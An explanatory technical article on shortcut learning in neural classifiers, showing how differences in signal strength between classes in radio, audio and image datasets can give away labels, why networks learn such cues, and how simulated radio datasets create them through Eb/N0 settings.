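# Signal strength as a shortcut for neural classifiers, and how to build datasets that prevent it

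## What it means for signal strength to give away the class

A neural classifier is a program that sorts inputs, such as radio recordings, sounds or photographs, into classes. Training adjusts the program's many weights until its answers match the labels on a set of examples. Any property of the examples that correlates with the labels can produce that match. Signal strength often correlates with the labels for reasons unrelated to the classes.

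Suppose a team wants to distinguish type A radio transmitters from type B by the shape of their waveforms. Both types transmit at the same power, but the type A units happen to be on a bench 10 metres from the receiving antenna and the type B units on another bench at 20 metres. In open space, received power falls with the square of the distance, so the type A recordings are about four times as strong. A network can then label every recording correctly by strength alone. If it relies on that, it will label a type A unit as B when someone moves the unit to the far bench.

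The shape of the waveform is the *intended feature* here, the property that defines the class and should decide the label. Strength is a *nuisance variable*, a property of the input that the classifier should not use to decide the label. The rule "strong means A" is a *shortcut*, a decision rule that uses a nuisance variable because it predicts the label in the training data, and that fails when the correlation changes. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) groups a wide range of failures under that name. In one case, a pneumonia detector learned to recognise which hospital an X-ray came from, for instance by a metal token on the scan, and did well because some hospitals had more pneumonia than others.

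Researchers also use an older name, the Clever Hans effect, for cases where a classifier gets its answers from a cue that nobody meant to supply. Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping its hoof. In 1907 the psychologist Oskar Pfungst showed that the horse was reacting to involuntary movements by its questioner.

The problem with the two benches also occurs in real research on radio fingerprinting, which identifies devices by small peculiarities in their signals. In *What Does an RF Fingerprint Identify?*, Han (2026) points out that high accuracy on a benchmark does not show what the benchmark measures, because the hardware model may correlate with antenna position, capture session or receiver configuration. Han took Wi-Fi recordings of 134 devices from four hardware generations and tested whether a model could recognise the generation of devices absent from its training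 data. The true grouping scored higher than all 999 random groupings of the same sizes, although the estimated information about generation was about zero bits. The effect could come from the chips or from where the devices stood during recording, and the data cannot separate the two.

### Power, decibels and signal-to-noise ratio

The power of a digitised signal is, up to a constant, the average of its squared sample values. Doubling the amplitude therefore quadruples the power. Engineers usually compare powers in decibels (dB), a unit that ITU (2015), the United Nations agency for telecommunications, defines through the decimal logarithm of the ratio of two powers:

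difference in dB = 10 · log₁₀(P₁ / P₂)

A factor of ten in power is 10 dB, a factor of two is about 3 dB, and a factor of four, which is the gap between the two benches, is about 6 dB.

A recording also contains noise, such as interference from other transmitters and thermal noise from the receiver. The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) is the signal power divided by the noise power, usually in decibels. "Signal strength" can mean absolute power or SNR. Moving a transmitter closer raises both. Amplifying an existing recording by 6 dB multiplies both signal and noise power by four, so the SNR doesn't change. A noisy fan in the room where a team records one class of sounds lowers their SNR without changing how loud the sounds themselves are. Either quantity can reveal the class, and equalizing one across classes does not equalize the other.

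### How much of the label strength reveals

Write Y for the label, Z for the nuisance variable and X for the recording that the network receives. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Out-of-distribution Generalization in the Presence of Nuisance-Induced Spurious Correlations*, describe the situation with a formula in which D stands for the setting, such as a laboratory or a city street:

p_D(y, z, x) = p(y) · p_D(z | y) · p(x | z, y)

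The factor p(y) is how common each class is. The factor p(x | z, y) is the distribution of recordings for a given class and strength. It is the same in every setting, since a type A unit at 20 metres in open space produces the same kind of recording no matter who put it there. Only p_D(z | y), the distribution of strength within each class, changes between settings. On the benches, all type A units have one strength and all type B units have another. Outside the laboratory, units of either type may be at any distance.

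Strength gives away the class, at least in part, whenever its distribution p(Z | Y) differs between classes. Equal averages are not enough to prevent this. If every type A recording had medium strength, while half of the type B recordings were weak and half were strong, the averages could be equal and strength would still identify the class of every recording.

For two equally common classes there is an exact measure of how much Z reveals. The best possible rule looks at each value z and picks the class in which that value is more frequent. It is right with probability

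Σ_z max( ½ p(z | A), ½ p(z | B) )

The larger of two numbers equals half their sum plus half their absolute difference. Putting this into the sum, and using the fact that each distribution adds up to 1, gives

best accuracy from Z alone = (1 + TV) / 2, where TV = ½ Σ_z | p(z | A) − p(z | B) |

TV is the total variation distance between the two distributions. It runs from 0, when they are identical, to 1, when they have no values in common, so the accuracy runs from 50% to 100%. *Generalized Bhattacharyya and Chernoff upper bounds on Bayes error using quasi-arithmetic means* (Nielsen, 2014) derives the same result in terms of error, with a minimum of (1 − TV)/2.

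Now suppose the team moves its transmitters around but still usually keeps type A closer to the receiver. It makes 1,000 recordings of each type and sorts them into three levels of signal strength.

| Strength | Type A recordings | Type B recordings | Difference in share | Best guess | Correct guesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 100 | 500 | 0.40 | B | 500 |
| Medium | 300 | 300 | 0.00 | either | 300 |
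| Strong | 600 | 200 | 0.40 | A | 600 |
| Total | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.80 | | 1,400 |

Half of 0.80 is 0.40, so the formula gives (1 + 0.40)/2 = 70%, which matches the count of 1,400 right out of 2,000. As a quick check, the smaller shares in each row add up to 0.10 + 0.30 + 0.20 = 0.60, which is 1 − TV. *Algorithms and Hardness for Estimating Statistical Similarity* (Bhattacharyya, Gayen and colleagues, 2025) attributes this identity to Scheffé. Half of 0.60 is 0.30, so the error is 30%.

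Real signal strengths vary continuously. If the decibel values in each class follow a bell curve with the same standard deviation σ, and the two averages lie d decibels apart, the best accuracy possible from strength alone is Φ(d / 2σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. *How Much Do RF Drone Benchmarks Overstate?* (Shulman, 2026) uses this expression for simulated recordings. With a 6 dB gap and a standard deviation of 4 dB, the accuracy is 77%. More consistent recording makes the problem worse. If the team keeps the strength of each type steady enough to reduce the standard deviation to 1 dB, the same 6 dB gap allows 99.9% accuracy.

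When the classes are unequal in size, accuracy is a poor measure of how much strength reveals about the class. If the shares in the table stay the same but only one recording in five is type A, the best rule that uses strength is right 80% of the time. A rule that always answers B does equally well, so strength seems to add nothing. Yet type A makes up three in seven of the strong recordings and only one in 21 of the weak ones, so a network can still use strength alongside other cues. Giving both classes equal weight in the accuracy calculation makes this difference show up in the result.

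The formula gives how well a classifier could do using signal strength alone. On real data, a nuisance-only baseline, which is a classifier that receives only the nuisance variable, can estimate this. The formula does not predict whether a network will learn to use signal strength, but training often favours the cue that groups most of the examples. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (Lim, Kim and Moon, 2026) shows this for simple linear networks.

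A network that follows the rule in the table will lose its 70% accuracy once the transmitters leave the laboratory. If signals from both types then have the same distribution of strengths, it will label the same fraction of each type as A, and its accuracy will be exactly 50%. If type B is now nearer and the two columns of the table are swapped, its accuracy will fall to 30%.

### Why a randomly drawn test set does not reveal the problem

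The usual way to check a classifier is to set aside a random part of the data, train on the rest and measure accuracy on the part set aside. This catches a network that has memorised its training examples, but not one that has learned a shortcut, because the shortcut also works on the test data. If the team draws 200 recordings of each type at random from the table, it should expect about 20 weak, 60 medium and 120 strong ones of type A, and 100, 60 and 40 of type B. The strength rule gets 280 of these 400 right, which is 70% again. A larger test set would only estimate that figure more precisely.

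Geirhos and colleagues trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. At least three rules worked on the training pictures: the shape, the position in the frame, and the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. The pixel count is close to a measure of signal strength. All three rules also worked on a test set drawn from the same source, so the test score could not reveal which one the network used. The network had learned position, and its accuracy fell to chance when the stars and moons appeared elsewhere in the frame. Testing with stars and moons of random sizes would likewise have exposed a network that relied on pixel count.

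In *Gradient-based Model Shortcut Detection for Time Series Classification*, Ibarra, Cantu and colleagues (2025) planted an amplitude cue in GunPoint, a dataset of human movements. They added a small spike at a fixed position to every training example of one class and left the test data unchanged. Test accuracy fell from 90% to 49%. When they repeated this on 40 two-class datasets, at least 24 showed a clear effect. The drop was visible only because the test examples had no spike. If they had added the spike before splitting the data randomly, it would have marked the same class in the test set too, and the score would most likely have looked excellent.

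Many signal datasets consist of a few long recordings cut into short segments. If the segments are split at random, the same recording can appear in both the training and test sets, and a classifier can succeed by recognising the recording from its background noise or level. Shulman measured this effect on DroneRF, a public set of drone radio signals. For two drone types, the macro-F1 score (an average over classes that penalises both missed and false identifications) was 0.74 with segments split at random and 0.46, chance level, with whole recordings held out. *EchoHawk* (2026), a project on detecting drones by their sound, describes the same risk in audio.

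However, holding out whole recordings does not remove a difference that runs through an entire class. If the team recorded every type A unit on the near bench, the held-out recordings of type A come from the near bench too. Having few recordings can also create such a difference, even if every class was recorded on the same bench. DroneRF has four independent recordings of each of the two types that Shulman compared, and one of a third type. The average strengths of classes with four recordings each will differ by chance, and when a class has only one recording, anything peculiar to that recording, including its level, is peculiar to the class.

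No learning algorithm can always work out from the training data alone which cue is the right one. *Nuisances via Negativa* (Puli, Joshi and colleagues, 2022) proves that for any learning algorithm there is a family of settings in which some predictor reaches 90% accuracy everywhere, yet the algorithm, after training on data from one setting, does no better than 50% in another. The bench recordings illustrate why. The same recordings with the same labels could come from a project to identify transmitter types or from a project to tell near transmitters from far ones, so no analysis of the files can recover which project it was. That knowledge has to come from outside the training data, through a test in which strength and type no longer go together or through a person who knows how the team made the recordings.

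### When strength is a legitimate feature

A classifier should sometimes use signal strength. A receiver that detects whether anyone is transmitting, for example, should look for extra power. *Physical Layer-Based Device Fingerprinting for Wireless Security*, a 2025 survey, describes systems that use received power to check a transmitter's identity. Distance is a nuisance in the bench example, but these systems use it as evidence. If the receiver has the genuine transmitter's distance, it computes the power that should arrive and compares it with the power it measures. The two values differ if an impostor transmits from another distance.

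A classifier can rely on signal strength only if the strength follows from the class and will still do so in use. Suppose type A had a 10-watt amplifier and type B a 1-watt amplifier. That 10 dB difference comes from the design of the transmitters, so another team in another building would find it too. It still may not help if the units in use can be anywhere from 10 metres to a kilometre away, because distance alone then changes the received power by up to 40 dB in open space, and a threshold that worked at a fixed distance is of little value. The gap between the benches, by contrast, comes from how the team made the data, and it would disappear if someone moved the benches.

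Researchers who study other kinds of data define shortcuts in much the same way. *An Intervention-Based Framework for Shortcut Diagnosis in Spoofing Countermeasures* (2026), on systems that detect faked speech, treats an association as a shortcut when it depends on the training protocol rather than on the process that generates the fakes. It also separates shortcuts from an ordinary change of conditions, which lowers the accuracy of almost any model without showing that the model learned the wrong features. In radio, weak signals are harder to classify because noise hides the waveform, so poor results at low SNR do not prove that a network relies on strength. One-sided errors are stronger evidence, for example when the network labels weak type A units as B but still labels weak type B units correctly.

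A difference in signal strength can have both a legitimate and an accidental cause. In *All I Hear is Noise?*, Jouaiti and Ma (2026) studied TORGO, a set of recordings of people with and without dysarthria, a speech disorder caused by impaired muscle control. The most influential features in one of their classifiers were related to loudness. Loudness could be a real symptom, since dysarthria affects how loudly people speak, but it also depends on the recording gain and the distance between mouth and microphone. A classifier using features from a pretrained speech network scored 0.90 on the stretches without speech and 0.87 on the full recordings, where 1 is perfect. A classifier that detects a symptom of speech should not do better when nobody is speaking, so this result makes it harder to attribute the loudness differences to dysarthria alone. The evidence is weak, since TORGO has only 15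 speakers and about a fifth of them were in the test set. But without notes on gain and microphone distance, there is no way to tell how much of the difference in loudness comes from the speakers themselves.

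## Why a network uses strength when it predicts the label

In the recordings from the two benches, a network could get every label right from either the waveform's shape or its strength. Nothing in the training objective favours shape. Training begins with small weights and repeatedly changes them in the direction that reduces the error fastest, so early on the network relies on whichever feature reduces the error faster. A classifier with only two weights shows why that feature is often strength.

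### The first training step

Logistic regression multiplies each feature by a weight, adds the results to get an output f, and converts f into the probability that a recording is type A, 1/(1 + e^(−f)). Suppose it receives a shape score, which averages +1 for type A and −1 for type B, and a strength score, which averages +3 for type A and −3 for type B. Any spread around these averages is also three times as wide for strength. The two features then differ only in scale, so a threshold at zero predicts the label equally well with either one.

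Let y be +1 for type A and −1 for type B, and let η be the learning rate, which controls the size of each step. With cross-entropy, the usual loss function for classification, one step of gradient descent adds this amount to the weight of a feature x:

η · average of [ y·x / (1 + e^(y·f)) ]

Both weights start at zero, so f is 0 and the denominator is 2. The average of y·x is 1 for shape and 3 for strength. With η = 0.2, the weight of shape becomes 0.1 and the weight of strength 0.3. For a typical type A recording, the output is now 0.1 × 1 + 0.3 × 3 = 0.1 + 0.9. Strength contributes nine times as much as shape because its weight and its score are both three times as large. Moving the type A unit to the far bench changes its scores to +1 and −3. The output is then 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8, and the classifier labels the unit B.

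In this linear classifier, strength gains its early advantage from its larger scale, but whether the advantage lasts depends on the data. If the scores don't vary within each class, every later step also changes the weights in the ratio 1 to 3, and strength keeps nine tenths of the output for good. If the scores vary independently within each class and the classes overlap, some type A recordings have a misleading strength score and others a misleading shape score. The errors on these recordings gradually correct the weights until the two features contribute equally, whatever their scale.

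### Reading strength in one layer

A network has to compute signal strength from the raw recording, and a convolutional network can do this in its first layer. The layer slides short filters along the signal, and at each position it multiplies the samples by the filter's weights and adds the products. A rectifier then replaces negative values with zero, and average pooling takes the mean over the whole recording.

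If a signal has the samples 2, −1, 3 and −2, a filter with a single weight of 1 followed by a rectifier gives 2, 0, 3 and 0, with a mean of 1.25. A filter with a single weight of −1 followed by a rectifier gives 0, 1, 0 and 2, with a mean of 0.75. The two means add up to 2, the mean amplitude of the signal. If the signal is twice as strong, they add up to 4.

A waveform swings about equally in both directions, so without the rectifier its average would be close to zero at any strength. A purely linear network therefore cannot measure strength from raw samples, though it can from a photograph's brightness or a spectrogram (a chart of power over time and frequency), because those values already rise with power.

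The filters don't need training to measure strength. For any positive number c, max(0, c·u) equals c·max(0, u), so if the layer adds no constants, doubling the input doubles the pooled output of every filter, including the random filters a network starts with. For white Gaussian noise with root-mean-square amplitude A, a filter whose squared weights add up to W² has an expected pooled output of A·W/√(2π), or about 0.4·A·W. The network therefore starts training with many measurements of strength, and its last layer only has to put a threshold on them.

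Other differences between signals take more work to extract. The modulation schemes QPSK and 16-QAM, for example, are ways of encoding bits in a radio wave. QPSK switches between four phases at one amplitude, while 16-QAM uses sixteen combinations of phase and amplitude. To separate them at any strength, a classifier can divide the average fourth power of the amplitude by the square of the average power. Without noise, and with one sample per symbol, this ratio is 1 for QPSK and 1.32 for 16-QAM. The division cancels the signal's strength, but a network has to adjust several filters against each other or use further layers to approximate such a ratio. Noise also shrinks the gap between the two ratios, from 0.32 to 0.08 when the noise is as powerful as the signal (an SNR of 0 dB). A 6 dB difference in the level of the whole recording still doubles the pooled output.

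### Simplicity bias and gradient starvation

Researchers first described the pull towards easy features as a *simplicity bias*. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, measured how simple a feature is by counting the straight pieces a decision boundary needs to get the best accuracy from that feature alone. For strength, each piece is a threshold. Strength needs one threshold on the two benches, but two in the earlier example where the type A recordings lay between weak and strong type B ones, so it is a less simple feature there by this measure.

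"The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks" describes experiments on datasets in which several features each predicted the label perfectly but differed in simplicity. To find out which features a trained network used, the researchers shuffled a feature's values among the test examples. Shuffling the simplest feature reduced accuracy to 50%, while shuffling all the others had no effect. The networks relied on the simplest feature even when noise made it only about 95% accurate and the complex features remained perfect. In a version with images, each example was a handwritten digit stacked on a photograph, either a zero with a car or a one with a truck. The networks classified these by the digit alone.

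*From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026), a later analysis of the same stacked images, complicates that last result. It finds that the dominant components of trained networks generally do respond to the photograph. Both results can hold because the shuffling test measures what determines the final answer, and a network can contain information that hardly affects its answers.

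*Gradient starvation* is an explanation of why the slower feature fails to catch up. The term comes from *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018), which describes how the most frequent features in a class slow down the learning of rarer ones. In the update rule above, the factor 1/(1 + e^(y·f)) is the probability that the classifier assigns to the wrong label. It starts at 0.5 and falls to 0.047 once y·f reaches 3. If strength alone brings y·f to 3 on nearly every recording, updates to the weight of shape become about ten times smaller, even if the network has learned little about shape.

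Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020) defined this formally in *Gradient Starvation*. One feature starves another if strengthening the first reduces the trained network's response to the second. They proved that this happens when two features are slightly coupled and differ in strength, assuming the network is so wide that its output is nearly linear in its weights. They also demonstrated it by training a small network to classify points in a plane. When no straight line could separate the two classes, the network learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. When the classes were shifted slightly to leave a gap of 0.1 between them, it used only the horizontal coordinate. Longer training, a different optimiser and standard regularisation methods such as dropout did not restore the curved boundary. A penalty on the size of the network's output did, because it stops the easy feature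 from making the output so large that the gradients vanish.

### Predictivity and availability

*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes two properties that may lead a network to rely on a feature. *Predictivity* is how often the feature indicates the right label, and *availability* is how easily the network can extract it from the input. Amplifying a feature, either by giving it a larger range or by repeating it in many parts of the input, can make it more available. Signal strength is highly available in this sense because it affects every sample of a recording.

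The experiments used artificial data with two features. The intended feature was right 90% of the time, while the shortcut feature varied in predictivity and amplification. When both were equally predictive, networks relied more on the amplified feature. With enough amplification, they favoured it even when it was less predictive, for example at 85% accuracy and 64 times the amplitude. This bias was larger in deeper networks. ResNet-18, a standard image network, showed a similar bias on pictures of a coloured circle and a coloured square, relying too much on whichever shape covered more pixels.

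Linear models, however, were nearly unbiased. This agrees with the logistic regression above, because each feature was wrong at least 10% of the time, so the data contained plenty of exceptions. Adding just one layer of rectifiers produced a bias that the exceptions did not correct.

Hermann and colleagues also derived how a feature's amplification trades off against its reliability in an idealised two-layer network with rectifiers. Let a be a feature's amplification and μ the distance of its class averages from zero, in standard deviations. The network is more sensitive to the feature with the larger product a·μ. A feature that is right 90% of the time has μ = 1.28, and one that is right 85% of the time has μ = 1.04, so the network is more sensitive to the less reliable feature once its amplitude is 1.24 times as large, a difference of less than 2 dB. The derivation gives the direction of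 the bias but little information about its size, so 1.24 should not be treated as a threshold for real networks. It assumes very little spread within each class and approximates the rectifier network by a simpler function, and the difference in sensitivity appears only in the ninth derivative of the measure they use.

They also ran a test closer to practice, on photographs from Waterbirds. In this dataset, a classifier must tell waterbirds from landbirds, and the background, water or land, usually matches the bird. They kept the bird 99% predictive of the label and varied how predictive the background was. As the background became more predictive, accuracy on birds with the wrong background fell much further than it would for a statistically optimal classifier. Accuracy partly recovered when they enlarged the birds, removed patches of the background or took away its colour, although none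 of these changes made the bird a more reliable cue.

### Shortcuts in the neural tangent kernel

The *neural tangent kernel* provides a way to calculate how fast a network learns each feature. For two inputs x and x′, it is the inner product of two gradients:

K(x, x′) = ∇f(x) · ∇f(x′)

Each gradient lists how much the network's output changes when each weight changes slightly. If the kernel K(x, x′) is large, a training step that raises the output for x also raises it for x′. In an extremely wide network, the kernel barely changes during training, which makes the equations solvable.

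The network's output can be split into patterns across the data, called eigenfunctions of the kernel, that training learns independently of each other. Each pattern's eigenvalue λ determines how fast training learns it. With squared-error loss, the fraction of a pattern's error that remains after time t is e^(−ηλt), where η is the learning rate. For a linear model, the kernel is the inner product of the inputs. If the shape score were always ±1 and the strength score always ±3, and the two varied independently, their eigenvalues would be 1 and 9. By the time the error in the strength pattern had fallen to 1%, 60% of the error in the shape pattern would remain.

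Lim and colleagues, whose result for linear networks came up earlier, applied this to data that forms clusters. Each cluster k contains a share π_k of the examples, has its centre at μ_k, and spreads around it in a bell curve with variance σ_k² in every direction. In the simple case where the centres lie at right angles to each other, the eigenvalue for the direction of cluster k is

λ_k = Σ_j π_j σ_j² + π_k ‖μ_k‖²

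The sum is the same for all directions, so training is fastest along the direction of the cluster with the most examples or the most distant centre. A shortcut by definition works for most of the training examples, so the examples that fit it form the large clusters. In this sense, shortcut features are the top eigenfunctions of the kernel.

Faster learning would matter little if the slower features caught up. For the fully trained network, Lim and colleagues calculate the size of the weight on each direction as

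w_k = π_k ‖μ_k‖ / (Σ_j π_j σ_j² + π_k ‖μ_k‖²)

Suppose one cluster holds 95% of the data and another 5%, with both centres at distance 1. If the variance within each cluster is 0.1, the weights are 0.90 and 0.33, so the direction of the large cluster dominates. If the variance is 0.001, they are 0.999 and 0.98, and the imbalance almost disappears. The lasting effect therefore comes from having both unequal cluster sizes and spread within the clusters. An output penalty like the one in *Gradient Starvation* doesn't remove this effect, because as the penalty grows, the decision boundary approaches the one that squared-error training gives, which already leans towards the large clusters.

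These formulas hold for linear networks and bell-shaped clusters, and the one for learning speed also assumes infinite width. The analysis also covers only clusters whose centres are at similar distances from zero, but signals of different strengths often differ in exactly that distance. Moving a centre farther from zero increases the eigenvalue, but once the distance is large, it also reduces the final weight w_k. The kernel is therefore a good explanation of why a network learns to use strength early in training, but a less certain guide to how much the trained network depends on it.

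To test the idea on real images, Lim and colleagues took a ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and trained it on a version of Waterbirds where 95% of the birds had the matching background. The network recognised 93% of waterbirds on water but only 47% of those on land. It mistook 24% of landbirds on water for waterbirds, but fewer than 1% of landbirds on land. To describe this behaviour, they defined a "shortcut label" that counts a bird as a waterbird only if it is one and has water behind it. Availability, which they define as how closely a set of labels lines up with the kernel's top eigenfunctions, was higher for the shortcut label than for the true one.

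Two problems weaken this evidence. The shortcut label was built from the network's own predictions, so it was bound to fit them well. The differences in availability were also small. With squared-error loss, the difference was about 0.018, with a spread of 0.008 over five runs. With cross-entropy, it was 0.015, and the reported spread was three times as large.

In another experiment, measuring availability did not identify the shortcut. Lim and colleagues made the birds 40% smaller and trained the same type of network from scratch. Its final predictions matched the background more closely than the birds, yet the background had lower availability than the true labels throughout training. The network first learned to label every picture a landbird, which is right for 78% of the examples, and only later learned to use the background, which is right for 95%. Availability reflects how quickly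 a network learns something, so it was low for a shortcut learned late. A network trained on a radio dataset with unequal classes could likewise begin by always choosing the larger class and start using strength afterwards, so a check early in training could miss the shortcut.

Availability also depends on what the network has already learned. A ResNet-18 trained from scratch relied on colour to classify pictures of dogs and cats in which most cats were dark and most dogs bright. One pretrained on ImageNet, which contains many dogs and cats, relied more on the animal.

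### Correlation as a condition for the shortcut

Signal strength is the easiest cue for a radio classifier to use, but it reduces the training error only if it helps to predict the label. For example, in *Classification of Radio Signals Using Truncated Gaussian Discriminant Analysis*, Persons, Wong and colleagues (2020) trained a convolutional network on four modulation schemes, including QPSK and 16-QAM, with 16,000 simulated signals of each. They drew the SNR of every signal at random between 0 and 20 dB, with the same distribution for all four schemes, so a classifier given only the SNR would have been right 25% of the time, no better than guessing.

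They then removed the network's last layer and modelled the distribution of the 50 values that fed into it. Some of these values followed a bell curve with one end cut off, which is the "truncated Gaussian" of the title. By comparing a new signal with the distributions for each modulation scheme at 0, 5, 10, 15 and 20 dB, they could estimate its SNR as well as its modulation. For the four training schemes, the SNR estimate was right at least 99.7% of the time at 0 dB and between 67% and 83% of the time at 20 dB. The network had encoded the SNR even though it was not trained to and the SNR did not indicate the class.

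For two schemes that encode bits in the frequency of the signal, GFSK and GMSK, the values contained much less information about SNR. Across five networks with different training classes, the estimates were exactly right for 36% to 51% of these signals, compared with 20% for guessing among five levels. This was true even of a network trained to tell the two schemes apart. Persons and colleagues suggest that SNR was not useful for separating these two classes, so the network did not learn to represent it. That may be part of the reason, but the signals themselves may matter more. A network that had never trained on any frequency-based scheme estimated the SNR of GMSK signals correctly 51% of the time, slightly more often than the one trained on both.

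A network can therefore encode strength whether or not strength correlates with the class, but it uses strength as a shortcut only if the two are correlated. Noise changes the waveform, so almost anything a network computes from the waveform will vary with SNR. The last layer can use that information straight away if the distribution of strength differs between classes, but gains nothing from it if the distribution is the same in every class, as it was here.

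Between these extremes, networks usually combine the features. Li, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, trained networks on handwritten digits whose colour largely matched the label. The networks learned the colour early in training and later relied mainly on the digit. In a similar experiment with 95% agreement between colour and label, Lim and colleagues measured about 92% accuracy on test images where colour was uninformative, compared with over 98% for a network trained on the ordinary digits, so the colour reduced accuracy but did not stop the network from using the digit.

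Li and colleagues found that random noise in the images made their networks rely more on colour, even though the noise contained no information about the label. Smaller training batches, which make each training step more erratic, reduced the reliance on colour. Noise could have a similar effect in radio, where it obscures the waveform before it obscures a large difference in level.

The correlation strength needed to do serious damage varies between datasets. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (2026) compares methods for removing shortcuts on test data where the correlation was reversed. On altered handwritten digits, the methods had little advantage over ordinary training when up to 85% of the training examples with the shortcut feature belonged to the associated class. At 95%, most of them improved the AUROC (50% for guessing, 100% for perfect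 ranking) by 5 to 10 percentage points. The pattern was less regular on chest X-rays. This evidence is indirect, because a method can also fail to help for reasons unrelated to how much the network relies on the shortcut.

### Why more data with the same correlation does not help

More recordings from the same two benches would not solve the problem, because none of them would show a strong type B unit or a weak type A unit. If one recording in a hundred did, a larger dataset would contain more of these exceptions, but they would still make up only 1% of the recordings that each training step averages over.

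LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, proved a result of this kind for a two-layer ReLU network. Each input is a list of d values, all +1 or −1. The label depends on whether the first two values differ, so neither value predicts it alone. A third value equals the label in all but a small fraction of examples. The network trains on new examples at every step, so memorisation cannot explain the result.

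The weights for the shortcut and for the intended pair both grow exponentially at first, but the shortcut starts with an advantage of roughly a factor of √d, where d is the number of inputs. For 100 inputs, that factor is about ten. Once the shortcut dominates the output, gradient starvation almost stops the growth of the weights for the intended pair. As d increases, accuracy approaches 100% on examples that follow the shortcut and 0% on the exceptions. This happens even with about as many examples as the network would need to learn the pair without the shortcut.

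The proof requires exceptions to become vanishingly rare as d grows. But in a simulation with 100 inputs, the shortcut still dominated when one example in ten was an exception. With more exceptions, some neurons learned the intended pair after about 500 steps, while others kept the shortcut.

More data can help when the intended feature predicts the training labels better than the shortcut does. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) treats learning as a search for the shortest description of the labels. The length of a description is the number of bits needed to state a rule, plus some bits for every label that the rule predicts imperfectly. Suppose a strength rule takes 100 bits to state and another 0.5 bits per recording, while a waveform rule takes 2,100 bits and only 0.1 per recording. The waveform rule takes 2,000 more bits to state but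 saves 0.4 bits per recording, so it gives the shorter description once there are more than 5,000 recordings. If both rules predict the labels equally well, as on the two benches, the strength rule gives the shorter description for any number of recordings.

They tested this with coloured digits. The dataset sizes at which networks switched features closely followed the predicted sizes, with a correlation of 0.976. However, real networks switched gradually, and the theory considers only rules that each use a separate feature.

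The same calculation shows how more data can do harm. In some of these images, Marty and colleagues added small pixel patterns that predicted the label better than the digit did but took many examples to learn. As the dataset grew, the networks first relied more on the digit, then switched to the patterns. A shortcut can also predict the label better than the intended feature in a radio dataset. At low SNR, the waveform alone often isn't enough to tell QPSK from 16-QAM, so if the 16-QAM recordings are usually stronger, the most accurate rule for the training labels includes strength. Strength is simple enough for a network to use even with little data, but a subtler cue, such as the noise pattern of the receiver that recorded one class, may become a problem only once the dataset is large.

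## Setting signal levels in a simulated radio dataset

In a simulated dataset, a program generates every signal and adds the noise, so any difference in strength between classes comes from the program. The programmer can create such a difference by accident because radio engineers measure strength relative to noise in several ways, and under some of them a setting of 10 dB means a different strength for each class. The problem is easiest to see in modulation classification, where the classes often differ in the number of bits per symbol.

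### Symbols, bits and constellations

A digital radio sends data as a sequence of symbols. In the schemes considered first here, each symbol is a short stretch of radio wave with one of an agreed set of combinations of amplitude and phase. Engineers draw each combination as a point on a plane, with amplitude as the distance from the centre and phase as the angle, and call the set of points a constellation. BPSK has two points opposite each other, and QPSK has four on a circle. 16-QAM, 64-QAM and 1024-QAM have square grids of 4 by 4, 8 by 8 and 32 by 32 points.

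A symbol chosen from M points carries log₂ M bits, so a BPSK symbol carries one bit and a 1024-QAM symbol carries ten. Larger constellations send data faster, but at the same power their points lie closer together, so noise more easily causes a receiver to mistake one point for another.

Modulation classification means identifying a transmitter's modulation scheme from a recording of its signal. Each sample in the recording is a pair of numbers, I and Q, which are coordinates on the same plane as the constellation. The intended feature is the pattern of the points and the movements between them, and signal strength is a nuisance variable.

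### Energy per bit and energy per symbol

Let Es be the energy the receiver gets from one symbol, k the number of bits in the symbol, and N0 the noise power per hertz of bandwidth. The energy per bit is Eb = Es/k. Dividing both sides by N0 and converting to decibels gives

Es/N0 (dB) = Eb/N0 (dB) + 10 · log₁₀ k

| Scheme | Bits per symbol | Es/N0 minus Eb/N0 | Power relative to BPSK at equal Eb/N0 |
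|---|---|---|---|
| BPSK | 1 | 0 dB | 1 |
| QPSK | 2 | 3.0 dB | 2 |
| 16-QAM | 4 | 6.0 dB | 4 |
| 64-QAM | 6 | 7.8 dB | 6 |
| 1024-QAM | 10 | 10.0 dB | 10 |

The last column applies when all transmitters send the same number of symbols per second in the same noise. Modem designers like Eb/N0 because it accounts for the energy used to send each bit. But if every class in a dataset has the same Eb/N0, a 1024-QAM signal is ten times as powerful as a BPSK signal.

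The table is for uncoded signals. Most real systems add redundant bits so that the receiver can correct errors, which lowers the number of information bits per symbol. MathWorks' documentation page *AWGN Channel* gives the example of 8-PSK, which has three bits per symbol, used with a code that doubles the number of bits. Each symbol then carries 1.5 information bits, and the offset falls from 4.8 dB to 1.8 dB. If a program counts only information bits, two signals with the same constellation can differ in strength at the same Eb/N0.

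### How much the offset reveals

If the program draws Eb/N0 uniformly between −2 and 30 dB for every class, Es/N0 runs from −2 to 30 dB for BPSK and from 8 to 40 dB for 1024-QAM. The two ranges are each 32 dB wide and offset by 10 dB, so their total variation distance is 10/32, or 0.3125. The formula for the best accuracy from strength alone gives (1 + 0.3125)/2, so a classifier that uses only Es/N0 can be right 65.6% of the time.

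A narrower range makes the same offset more revealing:

| Eb/N0 in the dataset | 16-QAM or 64-QAM | QPSK or 16-QAM | BPSK or 1024-QAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform over 32 dB | 52.8% | 54.7% | 65.6% |
| Uniform over 12 dB | 57.3% | 62.5% | 91.7% |
| One fixed value | nearly 100% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |

With one fixed value, a network is limited only by how precisely it can measure strength. The average power of 4,096 independent noise samples is typically within about 1.6% (0.07 dB) of its true value. That error is much smaller than even the 1.8 dB gap between 16-QAM and 64-QAM.

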